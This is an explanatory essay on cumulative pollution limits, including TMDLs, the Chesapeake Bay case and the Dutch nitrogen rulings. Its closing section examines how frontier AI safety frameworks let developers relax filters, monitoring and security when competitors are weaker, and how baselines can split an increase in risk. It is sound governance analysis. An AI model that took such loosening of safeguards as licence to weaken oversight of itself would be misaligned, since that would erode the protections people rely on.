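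In their *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), 17 attorneys general cited EPA's 1996 warning that officials may find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has "equity in the ground". That concern is greatest in nonattainment areas, where a company could build most of a data centre before finding any offset credits.

Many data centres need no offsets because their generators have permits as small sources. CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) reports that EPA has proposed no longer requiring public participation in such permits, and warns that separate permits can hide the combined pollution of a cluster. Ohio's environmental agency supports the change because states could still choose to invite comments. If five unrelated companies in a severe area each kept their generators to 24 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, they could add 120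 tons without any federal offset, while a single plant emitting 120 tons would have to secure cuts of 156 tons.

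## Total maximum daily loads: pollution budgets for rivers and lakes

Offset rules leave out small sources, but American water law has a pollution total that includes every source. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, each state decides what a river or lake is for, such as swimming or trout, and sets quality standards for those uses. If ordinary controls on factories and sewage works are not enough to meet a standard, the state must calculate the most of that pollutant the water can receive without violating the standard. This pollution budget is called the total maximum daily load (TMDL). Unlike an air quality increment, which is a fixed total for pollution added since a baseline date, a TMDL also counts earlier pollution.

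States and EPA did very little to meet this duty until environmental groups sued them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013) counts 122 budgets in 1996 and 49,230 by 2012.

### How the budget adds up

EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* divides the sources into two groups. Point sources are pipes and other distinct outlets, and each one's share is a "wasteload allocation". Nonpoint sources are diffuse, such as runoff from fields and roads, and their share is a "load allocation", which also covers pollution that occurs naturally. The state also sets aside a margin of safety because it cannot know exactly how the water will respond:

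TMDL = sum of wasteload allocations + sum of load allocations + margin of safety

Suppose a lake can receive 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day before algae make it unfit for swimming. It now receives 170, most of it from farmland. The town's storm drains have a permit, so officials count them as a point source. Officials reserve 10 kilograms as a margin of safety, and another 10 come from natural sources they can't control. That leaves 80 for four sources that now emit 160. The table shows three ways to divide it.

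| Source | Today | Everyone cuts by half | Only farmland cuts | Pipes cut as far as they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage works | 40 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Food factory | 20 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Town's storm drains | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Farmland | 90 | 45 | 10 | 70 |
| Natural background | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Margin of safety | | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 170 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| What the lake receives if farmers cut nothing | 170 | 135 | 170 | 110 |

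All three plans satisfy the formula, and the Act does not require any particular one. Cutting everyone by half is harder on a factory that has already fitted good filters, though it looks fair. Relying on farmland may be cheapest, since a strip of grass beside a stream often costs less per kilogram than new equipment at a sewage works. Cutting the pipes hardest costs more but depends mainly on sources the state can control. The lake would still miss its standard under that plan if the farmers did nothing, because even closing all three pipes would only bring the load down to 100, with no margin of safety.

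None of these plans leaves room for a new factory. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* adds a fourth term to the formula, "reserve capacity", to allow for growth. Without a reserve, a new source can stay within the total only if another source's share shrinks.

### Who has to keep to a share

A TMDL does not bind anyone by itself. Factories and sewage works need discharge permits, whose limits must be consistent with their shares of the TMDL. If the sewage works has a permit limit of 20 and emits 25, it breaks the law.

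Most farmland needs no such permit. States offer farmers money and advice for measures such as fencing cattle out of streams, but farmers can decline. One Californian budget allowed point sources 5.5 pounds of nitrogen a day and required runoff to fall from about 84 pounds to 8.5, a cut of 90 per cent. Budgets often give only a single total for all diffuse sources. The one for Mariposa Lake in Iowa gives one phosphorus figure for 580 acres of farmland without identifying which fields contribute most, so farmers can't tell how much each of them should cut.

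EPA's guidance is meant to stop states from setting lenient limits for pipes by counting on cuts in diffuse pollution, such as farm runoff, that may never happen. When a river or lake receives both kinds of pollution, its budget should give "reasonable assurance" that the diffuse cuts will occur. GAO asked water experts to review 25 budgets, 13 of which fell under this guidance. Five of the 13 gave no assurance and six gave too little evidence, but EPA had approved them all. In 2000 EPA issued a rule that would have made assurances and detailed plans compulsory. Congress blocked the money to carry it out, and EPA withdrew the rule in 2002.

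States can go further under their own laws, and a few do to some extent. In Pronsolino v. Nastri (2002), Judge Berzon upheld EPA's power to require a pollution budget for California's Garcia River, where runoff is the only source of pollution. California could then use its own logging permits to enforce the cuts.

### A new copper mine on Pinto Creek

Pinto Creek, a desert stream east of Phoenix, already had too much copper from old mines when the Carlota Copper Company applied to discharge more from a new one. EPA's regulations bar a permit for a new source that would "cause or contribute to" a breach of a water quality standard. Where the water has a pollution budget, the applicant must also show that enough of the budget remains for its discharge, and that existing dischargers are on schedules designed to bring the water up to standard.

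EPA wrote a budget for the creek that included a share for Carlota, and required the company to reduce the copper coming from an abandoned mine upstream. EPA argued that this offset would leave the creek cleaner. Judge Hug, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Friends of Pinto Creek v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), rejected the permit. The budget showed only that the creek could meet its standard if everyone kept to their shares, and nobody had a plan to make that happen. In the lake example, officials could make room for a new factory by lowering the farms' share from 45 to 40 on paper, while the farms went on emitting 90.

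EPA also argued that only dischargers with permits needed schedules, and that the one existing permit holder was already complying. The court held that the condition covered any point source, with or without a permit. If cuts from those sources could not restore the creek, the state or Carlota would have to agree to a schedule for diffuse sources before EPA could issue the permit. An offset was not enough, because the aim was to meet the standard, not just to reduce pollution.

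Until then, regulators had thought an offset was enough, according to Legal Planet's *NPDES permits on impaired waterways* (2009). The Supreme Court had held in Arkansas v. Oklahoma (1992) that the Act does not ban all new discharges into water that fails its standard. But in that case EPA had found the discharge would cause no detectable change, which few new sources can claim.

The government's lawyers, Garre, Tenpas and colleagues, told the Supreme Court in *Carlota Copper Co. v. Friends of Pinto Creek* that the Ninth Circuit was wrong but that the case did not merit review. They contrasted it with a Minnesota case from the same year, in which the state's highest court upheld a permit for a new sewage works. The works would add 2,200 pounds of phosphorus a year to a river, while an upgrade at another works would remove 53,500. The water had no pollution budget, so the two extra conditions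 did not apply.

A newcomer may therefore face a stricter test on a river with a budget than on an equally polluted river without one, so companies have a reason to hope that the state is slow to write the budget. The Minnesota result looks sensible if the upgrade depended on the new works, but less so if the upgrade would have happened anyway. Air regulators have the same difficulty with surplus emission cuts. The Ninth Circuit's rule avoids the question of what would have happened anyway by requiring a plan for reaching the limit, but it can also block a project that would have left the water somewhat cleaner.

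### What officials reported in 2013

GAO surveyed the state officials responsible for a random sample of 191 budgets that EPA had approved by the end of 2007, and 93 per cent replied. The last row of the table combines the other two.

| | Point sources | Diffuse sources |
|---|---|---|
| Officials did not know whether sources had met their share | 36% | 48% |
| Sources had met it, where officials knew | 83% | 20% |
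| Officials could confirm that sources had met it, out of all budgets | About 53% | About 10% |

The 83 per cent probably overstates what the budgets achieved. In a 2009 study of 399 point source shares, EPA found that 68 per cent matched limits already in the permits, so those sources had nothing new to do. Another 11 per cent had led to a revised permit. The remaining 21 per cent needed a revision that officials had not made, and all of these involved town storm drains or sewers that overflow in heavy rain.

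The 20 per cent figure matters more because 93 per cent of all approved pollution budgets include diffuse sources. Officials reported that landowners were willing to do the work under 36 per cent of the sampled budgets, and that funding was sufficient for 14 per cent.

From 2002 to 2012, 2,108 waters that had failed their standards came to support all their intended uses, with a peak of 344 in 2010. These figures don't give a success rate, because one lake can have several budgets and some waters recover for other reasons. EPA has estimated that at past rates of funding and restoration, it would take more than 1,000 years to restore all the waters damaged by diffuse pollution.

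Some budgets would not restore the water even if everyone complied with them. In 17 of the 25 budgets that the experts reviewed, the state had not shown that dealing with the problem it had identified would be enough. One, for a mining area in Maryland, addressed acidity but not the damage to streambeds that was probably also harming wildlife.

Officials also have trouble keeping a running total. The Agriculture Department pays for much of the conservation work on farms, but a 2008 farm law restricts what its staff can reveal about where that work is, so EPA could not match projects to the rivers they were supposed to help. GAO reports that by 2018 EPA was encouraging states to get the data through agreements with the department.

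### The Chesapeake Bay

The largest test of the system is the Chesapeake Bay, whose catchment covers 64,000 square miles in six states and the District of Columbia. Nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae in the bay, and the algae leave parts of the water without enough oxygen for fish and crabs. On 29 December 2010 EPA set yearly limits of 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen, 12.5 million pounds of phosphorus and 6.45 billion pounds of sediment. These were cuts of roughly a quarter for nitrogen and phosphorus and a fifth for sediment. EPA divided the limits among 92 segments of the bay, and then among particular pipes and types of diffuse source. The target was to carry out 60 per cent of the measures needed to meet the limits by 2017 and all of them by 2025.

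The states drafted plans for meeting their shares, and EPA assessed whether the plans were credible. It doubted Pennsylvania's plan for urban storm water and West Virginia's plan for farms. EPA could not order farmers to cut more, so it warned that if either state fell short, it would demand larger cuts from point sources there.

The American Farm Bureau Federation and other trade groups sued, arguing that "total maximum daily load" means a single number, and that EPA had no power to divide it up, set target dates or ask states for assurances. Judge Ambro (2015), writing for the Third Circuit in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*, upheld the limits. He noted that the Act does not define the phrase, and that nobody could enforce the budget against a farmer until a state had put it into its own plans. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *American Farm Bureau et al v. EPA* records that the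 Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2016.

If the farm groups had won, the lake's budget would have been only the total of 100, with no separate limit for the sewage works. Associations of municipal sewage agencies joined the case on EPA's side. They had good reason to, because under a fixed total, sources that discharge through pipes will probably have to make any cuts that farms avoid. Ambro relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The Court said that earlier rulings based on the doctrine still stand, so the bay's limits are probably safer from legal challenge than a new budget of the same kind would be.

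Results have differed sharply between sectors. In 2016 EPA announced that the region's sewage works had together met their 2025 targets for nitrogen and phosphorus, about nine years early. Farms, the largest source of nitrogen, still had to make most of the remaining cuts. By 2023, according to model estimates, the measures in place would deliver all of the required sediment cut but only a little over half of the nitrogen cut.

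In 2020 Maryland, Virginia, Delaware and the District of Columbia sued EPA for accepting a Pennsylvania plan that, as written, fell short of the state's nitrogen target. EPA settled in 2023 and promised closer attention to Pennsylvania's farms. The region then missed the 2025 target. In December 2025 the states and the federal government approved a revised agreement that generally moves the deadline to 2040 but does not replace the 2010 limits.

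### San Francisco's sewers

If every discharger meets its permit limits and the water still doesn't meet its quality standard, someone has to find further cuts. Many permits addressed this with a general condition barring any discharge that contributed to a violation of the standard. In City and County of San Francisco v. EPA, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 on 4 March 2025 that the Clean Water Act does not allow such conditions.

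San Francisco's sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipes, and in heavy storms some of the mixture goes into the Pacific. The city's permit contained detailed requirements and a general condition on water quality, so the city could meet every detailed requirement and still face penalties because of the state of the ocean. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that EPA has to decide what a discharger must do and put that in the permit. He noted that before 1972, governments had to trace dirty water back to whoever had polluted it, which rarely succeeded, and that Congress had abandoned that approach. He added that the Clean Water Act has no method for dividing the blame when several dischargers pollute the same water.

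Morgan Lewis' *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority, US Supreme Court Holds EPA* (2025) explains that the ruling makes conditions based on the quality of the receiving water unenforceable. EPA can still impose specific limits and require particular practices. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the statute's words cover the conditions the Court rejected, and that EPA may need them when it lacks the information to write precise limits.

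Suppose the lake's officials had chosen to halve everyone's pollution. The sewage works, factory and town comply, the farmers do nothing, and the lake receives 135. Before the ruling, officials could have argued that the three dischargers were contributing to the failure. Now none of them has broken a rule, so officials have to recalculate the shares and write tighter limits into each permit, which could take years. Morgan Lewis reports that the backlog of permit renewals averaged 33 per cent nationwide in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits* (2025) argues that writing specific instructions for every permit is impractical and may leave the water with less protection.

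The majority's concern about fairness was reasonable, since the old condition could have held the sewage works responsible for the farmers' 45 kilograms. But the ruling makes it much more important to divide the total correctly, because there is no longer a general condition to fall back on if the shares are wrong. The ruling probably doesn't affect the Pinto Creek rule, which decides whether a new discharger gets a permit.

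### When part of the total is voluntary

A fixed total is useful even when some of its shares are voluntary. Officials can use it to set binding limits on discharges from pipes, as in the Chesapeake Bay, and to measure how far other polluters fall short of their targets. Maryland could sue over Pennsylvania's cleanup plan because both states had numerical pollution limits.

But a voluntary share can also weaken the binding ones. If officials count on farmland to make all the cuts and the farms don't make them, the sewage works keeps its limit of 40 and the lake stays at 170. Officials would do better to credit farms only with cuts supported by evidence and to set the pipes' limits accordingly. Reasonable assurance is meant to ensure this, and EPA's threat against Pennsylvania and West Virginia was a rare attempt to enforce it.

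Even that threat has a limited effect, because sewage works cannot cut more phosphorus than they emit. Once they have cut what they can, a state has to regulate farms, pay them enough to change or accept dirtier water. When Congress set up the voluntary programme in 1987, some members called it a starting point, to be changed if it did not significantly improve water quality. GAO recommended in 2013 that Congress consider changing it, and closed the recommendation in 2017 because Congress had not acted. EPA has declined to write stronger rules for the budgets. It told GAO in 2020 that it did not believe it had the authority, and had not changed its position by December 2023.

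## The Dutch nitrogen programme and its exemption for small deposits

In the lake example, officials could make room for a new factory by lowering the farms' share on paper while the farms kept polluting. The Netherlands tried something similar with nitrogen in 2015. The government forecast that pollution would fall, let new projects use up part of the expected reduction before it happened, and exempted the smallest projects from permits. The courts ended the programme four years later, and the country is still looking for a lawful replacement.

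### Alone or in combination

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of nature sites called Natura 2000. Article 6(3) covers any plan or project likely to affect such a site significantly, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". Officials may approve the plan or project only if they are certain it will not harm the site. The EU Court of Justice takes this to mean that no reasonable scientific doubt remains. Article 6(4) allows exceptions for overriding public interests if there is no alternative and the government compensates for the damage.

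Officials apply the test in two stages. They first ask whether objective evidence rules out a significant effect, alone or in combination with other projects. If it does, the project needs no nature permit. If not, it needs an "appropriate assessment", a full study of its effects on the site. The two stages resemble NEPA's, but NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project after studying it, which European law generally forbids.

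Assessments of cumulative effects must include old projects too. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU rules against Germany in habitats case* describes a 2017 ruling on a coal-fired power station near Hamburg, which would take cooling water from the Elbe and could kill fish migrating to protected sites upstream. The court held that Germany should have assessed the station together with a pumped-storage plant that had run since 1958. It also did not count the expected benefit of a new fish ladder, because when officials issued the permit, nobody could be sure the ladder would work.

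Officials measure harm from nitrogen against the critical load, the rate of deposition above which a habitat is at risk of damage. Ammonia from manure and nitrogen oxides from engines settle on the land, where they acidify the soil and feed grasses that crowd out heather and moss. The Dutch count deposits in moles of nitrogen (14 grams each) per hectare per year. The critical load of a raised bog is roughly 500 moles, or 7 kilograms.

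### Traffic through Ashdown Forest

Ashdown Forest is a protected heath in south-east England. In 2016 Lewes District Council and the South Downs National Park Authority adopted a joint plan for new housing, which would add about 190 vehicles a day to a road through the forest. Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, used a threshold of 1,000 extra vehicles a day, which it equated with about 1 per cent of the critical load. It advised the authorities to compare their plan alone with that threshold.

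The neighbouring Wealden District Council's plan would add about 950 vehicles. Neither plan alone would add 1,000, but together they would add 1,140. In Wealden District Council v. Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government (2017), Mr Justice Jay found Natural England's advice plainly wrong, because if 1,000 extra vehicles from one plan might harm the heath, 1,140 from two plans might too. He quashed the plan's housing policies only for the area inside the national park, because the challenge to Lewes had come too late.

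Jay did not object to the figure of 1,000. Once officials apply it to the sum of all current plans, it works as a shared limit on added traffic, much like an air quality increment. But it does not show whether existing traffic has already taken the forest over its critical load. The ruling did not establish that the traffic would harm the forest. Wealden later made the forest central to its own new plan. In December 2019 a planning inspector found that Wealden had not cooperated properly with its neighbours and Natural England, which judged the danger to be smaller than Wealden did.

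### Spending a forecast

The Dutch had a much harder problem because nitrogen was already causing trouble at 118 of about 160 Natura 2000 sites, and roughly 70 per cent of the nitrogen-sensitive habitat in them received more than its critical load. It is hard to be certain that any further deposit on such land is harmless.

The Programma Aanpak Stikstof, or PAS, began in July 2015. The government expected nitrogen deposits to fall because of existing policies and new measures, such as barns that release less ammonia and stricter rules on spreading manure. It allowed new deposits to use up part of the expected reduction, including half of the reduction from the new farm measures. It also paid for restoration work, such as raising water levels, to help habitats cope until nitrogen levels fell.

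What an owner had to do depended on the project's largest calculated deposit on any protected site.

| Deposit (moles per hectare per year) | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Nothing |
| Above 0.05, up to 1 | A notice to the authorities, for farms, industry and transport projects |
| Above 1 | A permit and a share of the room |

The programme kept a running total of deposits from small projects, a step that American significant impact levels do not require. Once these projects had used 95 per cent of the room set aside for them at a site, the exemption threshold there fell from 1 mole to 0.05, so on paper small deposits could not accumulate without limit.

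The programme's weak point was that it gave new projects room to deposit nitrogen based on forecast reductions. For example, a hypothetical heath can bear 1,000 moles and receives 1,500. Officials forecast a fall of 100 and allocate 40 of it to new projects, so they expect the heath to end at 1,440, still overloaded but better off. If the fall is only 30, the heath ends at 1,510, worse than before, and by then the new barns are built and their owners hold permits.

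### The rulings of 2018 and 2019

Two nature groups challenged permits for six livestock farms that relied on this room. The case reached the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, which put questions to the EU court.

In its answer of 7 November 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) allowed the general design. A country may assess a total amount of nitrogen for a whole programme in advance, and may exempt small projects if that assessment covers all the nitrogen they will add together. But the assessment may not count benefits that are uncertain when officials carry it out, whether they come from the programme's own measures, from restoration work, or from falls in pollution that would happen anyway.

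On 29 May 2019 the Council of State held that the programme failed this test. Officials had counted future benefits that they could not be sure of, so neither the permits nor the exemption had a valid basis. Research published later that year supported the court's doubt, suggesting that many low-emission barns were losing more nitrogen than officials had assumed.

### Farms and building sites without permits

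Permits that were already final stayed valid, but the ruling took effect immediately for everyone else. It affected every activity that caused nitrogen deposits on Natura 2000 sites and had a permit that could still be challenged, as the agriculture minister, Schouten (2019), told parliament. The exemptions for small deposits and for grazing and spreading manure also lapsed, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019). In a letter to parliament, *Voortgang Natura 2000* (2019), the Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit warned of serious consequences for flood protection, roads, housing and climate projects. Around 18,000 projects were at risk, according to press reports.

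The hardest hit were some 2,500 farms and other businesses that had filed a notice, as the government told them to, and now operated without the permit they turned out to need. Farmers protested on motorways in October 2019. In 2020 the government cut the daytime motorway speed limit to 100 kilometres an hour, mainly to offset nitrogen emissions from new housing.

Parliament created another exemption in 2021, for emissions during construction. The Council of State rejected it in November 2022 because the government again lacked a sound assessment of the total effect. The case concerned Porthos, a project to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea. Porthos won approval the next year, after a study of the affected sites found that its small, temporary deposits would do no lasting damage. The in-combination test therefore allows some additions to overloaded sites, but a developer has to justify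 them site by site, which takes time and money that a small builder may not have.

### Netting within one site

Many owners avoided needing a new permit by comparing a new activity with what their old permit allowed. From 2021 the Council of State accepted that a farmer needed no new permit if the new barns deposited no more nitrogen than the old permit allowed. It reversed that position on 18 December 2024. The comparison now belongs in the full assessment, where officials must also consider whether the nitrogen reduction is needed to protect the site before the farmer can use it to offset the new barns. The ruling applies retroactively to 2020, but owners who had already gone ahead have until 2030 to put their permits in order.

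Wynia's Week's *Wat bezielt de malle Raad van State in het stikstofdrama*, a hostile opinion piece, gives the example of a farmer whose old barns put 3 grams of nitrogen on a protected heath. If he replaces them with barns that deposit 2 grams, he has to seek a permit, because the official model counts deposits from 0.07 grams up. The complaint has some force, since a rule that makes cleaner barns harder to build will keep some old ones in use. But many old permits allowed more animals than the farmer kept, so a new barn could stay within the permit and still raise actual deposits. American offset rules deal with the same problem by crediting only real cuts that are not needed for any other programme.

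None of these rulings made the government reduce total nitrogen deposition. Greenpeace sued to force a reduction, and on 22 January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive habitat below its critical load by the end of 2030, starting with the most vulnerable. The target of half by 2030 was already in Dutch law. The law firm De Brauw (2025) compares the court's reasoning with that in the Urgenda climate case, and notes that the judgment has no direct consequences for individual permits.

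The state might have to cut back old permits to comply. A Council of State hearing on the permit for Schiphol airport, planned for 27 October 2026, was to consider whether ministers can be made to do so. In *27 oktober 10 uur, rechtszitting Raad van State*, Wösten (2026), a lawyer critical of the government, argues that officials have issued far too many permits for nature to recover without such cuts.

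### A limit based on the model's precision

Anyone who wants to build near a protected site has to use an official model called AERIUS Calculator, which counts deposits from 0.005 moles per hectare per year, about 0.07 grams. Supporters of a higher limit call this false precision, citing a 2020 advisory committee that used the phrase and Germany's limit of 21 moles. The committee also said that the very low figure was needed for now, because many small additions could otherwise add up to a large one.

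In January 2025 Arthur Petersen, a scientist whom the agriculture minister had asked for an opinion, recommended a limit of 1 mole. He reasoned that instruments cannot detect deposits below about 10 moles and that a safe limit should be a tenth of that. He argued that below 1 mole, nobody can say with enough certainty that a deposit differs from zero or comes from a particular source. EPA had defended its significant impact levels with a similar argument about noise. A 2024 study by the research institute TNO and the University of Amsterdam had found no basis in atmospheric science for any specific limit.

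Asked for advice, the Council of State (Raad van State, 2025) took no side on the atmospheric science but called the proposed limit legally vulnerable. Deposits too small for instruments to detect still land, and the model can estimate them, with about the same relative uncertainty for small sources as for large ones. Leaving small deposits out always makes the total too low. A limit tied to instruments would also shift whenever the instruments improved. The Council saw a risk that judges would treat the 1-mole limit as a policy threshold, like the PAS exemption, which used the same number. The limit would then be lawful only if officials had assessed all the exempted deposits beforehand.

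The advisers' argument is stronger, because small deposits add up whether or not instruments can detect them, as they do under EPA's levels. A better argument for the limit is what it would achieve. EIB (2025), an economic institute for the building industry, estimated that the limit would let 96 per cent of planned housing go ahead, with 23,000 extra homes by 2030, and called the effect on nature negligible. If that is right for all the exempted projects together, the government could show it in a programme-wide assessment, which the EU court allows, without arguing that the deposits cannot be traced.

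The precision argument also complicates netting. Landsadvocaat's *Rekenkundige ondergrens stikstofberekeningen*, a note by the government's lawyers, discusses whether the limit should apply to each deposit or only to the final difference. Suppose a farm would add 1.5 moles and buys out a neighbour who deposits 0.8. If the limit applies only to the difference, 0.7, the farm needs no permit. If it applies to each deposit, the 0.8 moles can't be traced to the neighbour, so the farm can't be credited with removing them and its figure stays at 1.5. The lawyers called this a scientific question and expected it to end up in court.

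### The plan for July 2027

Tiekstra's *Nieuwe poging snelle invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026) reports that two parties pressed the government in June 2026 to introduce the limit without further delay. On 3 November the government set a date of 1 July 2027, half a year earlier than planned. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), the government must first finalise its nitrogen targets and measures, rules for zones around vulnerable sites, and controls to stop deposits rising in particular regions. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil kleine stikstofuitstoot eerder vergunningvrij* (2026) adds that the minister wants to prevent many small projects from winning approval one after another. Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026) reports that on 20 November the government still described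 its conditions as firm and said it could introduce the limit only if it met them in time.

The government also wants to replace the critical load targets in Dutch law with emission targets for farming, industry and transport, to be met by 2035. Sectors can control their own emissions, so they would be easier to hold to account. But all the sectors could meet their targets while nitrogen deposition on a bog stayed above its critical load. The change would also remove the target that the Greenpeace judgment enforces, though the EU duty to stop sites from deteriorating would remain.

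The minister expects these conditions to deal with the legal risks, but legal experts quoted by Nieuws.nl fear that a court will reject the limit as it rejected the old exemption. A cap on successive small projects would answer much of the objection that small deposits add up. The timing is harder to defend, because the Council of State's advisers wrote in 2025 that a threshold is defensible only once the government has carried out a convincing set of restoration measures. The government's conditions require it to have adopted its measures by July 2027, and it will not measure progress for the first time until early 2028.

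## Marginal risk criteria in AI compared with the environmental rules

The Dutch government says it will exempt small nitrogen deposits again only once it has adopted measures to address total deposition. AI developers have written similar exemptions into their frontier safety frameworks without any measures to address total risk. Several developers' frameworks allow them to relax a model's safeguards if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. These safeguards include filters that block requests for help with weapons, monitoring of users, and security against theft of the model.

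### What the frameworks allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found some reference to competitors' models in six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon's reference was the least explicit. Its test is whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Microsoft explicitly compares its models with "open-weights" models, which anyone can download.

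Anthropic has changed its policy the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, in 2023, set safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organisation where Williams works.) The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards whenever another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the ground that its own addition to the risk would be small.

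Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list of measures for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

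The policy allows "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly on this argument, its regular risk report has to cover four things:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
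- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

Anthropic makes two promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff or have probably helped double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise applies if one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its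 own judgement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model, the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By then the company was already revising the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

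In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safeguards depended partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence from the third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in September. But it kept the option of lower security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

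Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies each have a model that could help a terrorist to the same degree, the terrorist could use either one, so on a literal reading neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

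The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to an absolute criterion. Signatories must define in advance which large-scale risks they will accept, and go ahead only if a model's risks are acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet the Code, has a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable. Williams and colleagues found that the Code seems to let a company consider openly downloadable models when deciding how well to secure its own, but that it is less clear whether the same reasoning can justify weaker safety measures.

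### The argument for comparing with competitors

Companies compare their models with others partly because they cannot estimate the total risk well, and partly to avoid waste. If anyone can already get a dangerous answer from one model, a company that blocks the same answer in another may make its product slower and more expensive without making anybody safer. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing.

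European transport regulators also use a marginal test, known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That standard becomes stricter as technology improves, whereas a clause about weaker competitors becomes looser when a competitor behaves badly.

Some critics object on moral grounds that "others are doing it too" does not normally excuse putting lives at risk. Defenders reply that careful developers don't rely on that excuse, because they expect their presence to make a good outcome more likely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this case for Anthropic, which he runs. He argues that when a leading company adopts safer practices, competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them, so the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. A company that lowers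 the total risk has a much better defence than one that adds only a small amount. But nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### What a company would have to know

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to show that the other model is dangerous enough, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is very difficult to show. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them.

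Judging another company's safeguards is harder still. Companies keep some of them confidential, and others operate before release, so a tester cannot see them in the model's behaviour. Competitive pressure also tends to bias these judgments towards finding the other company less careful.

Under established standards, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then analyses the risk, and then reduces it until it meets the criterion. Ziosi and colleagues describe this sequence and warn that emerging AI practices do not fully fit it and may even undermine it. Under a competitor clause, for example, a competitor's behaviour can change what counts as acceptable after the company has done its analysis. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, since what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other systems people combine with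 it. Comparing two models is therefore uncertain even when both companies are open about them.

The result of a marginal risk assessment depends on its baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether they measure from a world without modern AI or from the riskiest models already available. Anthropic uses both. For new biological weapons, its capability threshold compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, while its marginal risk analysis compares it with current systems. With a fixed baseline, every later increase in risk counts toward the total. A baseline of current systems includes each new release, so a developer can split an increase that would look too large into two smaller ones.

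### Whether AI risks add up

The environmental rules use totals because pollution adds up. Some AI risks do and some do not, as a few invented figures show.

Suppose an attacker wants help with a biological weapon and can choose among three companies' models. Each model's safeguards leave the attacker a different chance of success. An attacker who knows all three chances will choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so the risk is the largest of the three chances, not their sum.

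| Stage | Model A | Model B | Model C | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Company A relaxes its safeguards | 5% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Company C then improves | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Company C improves, but A never relaxed | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

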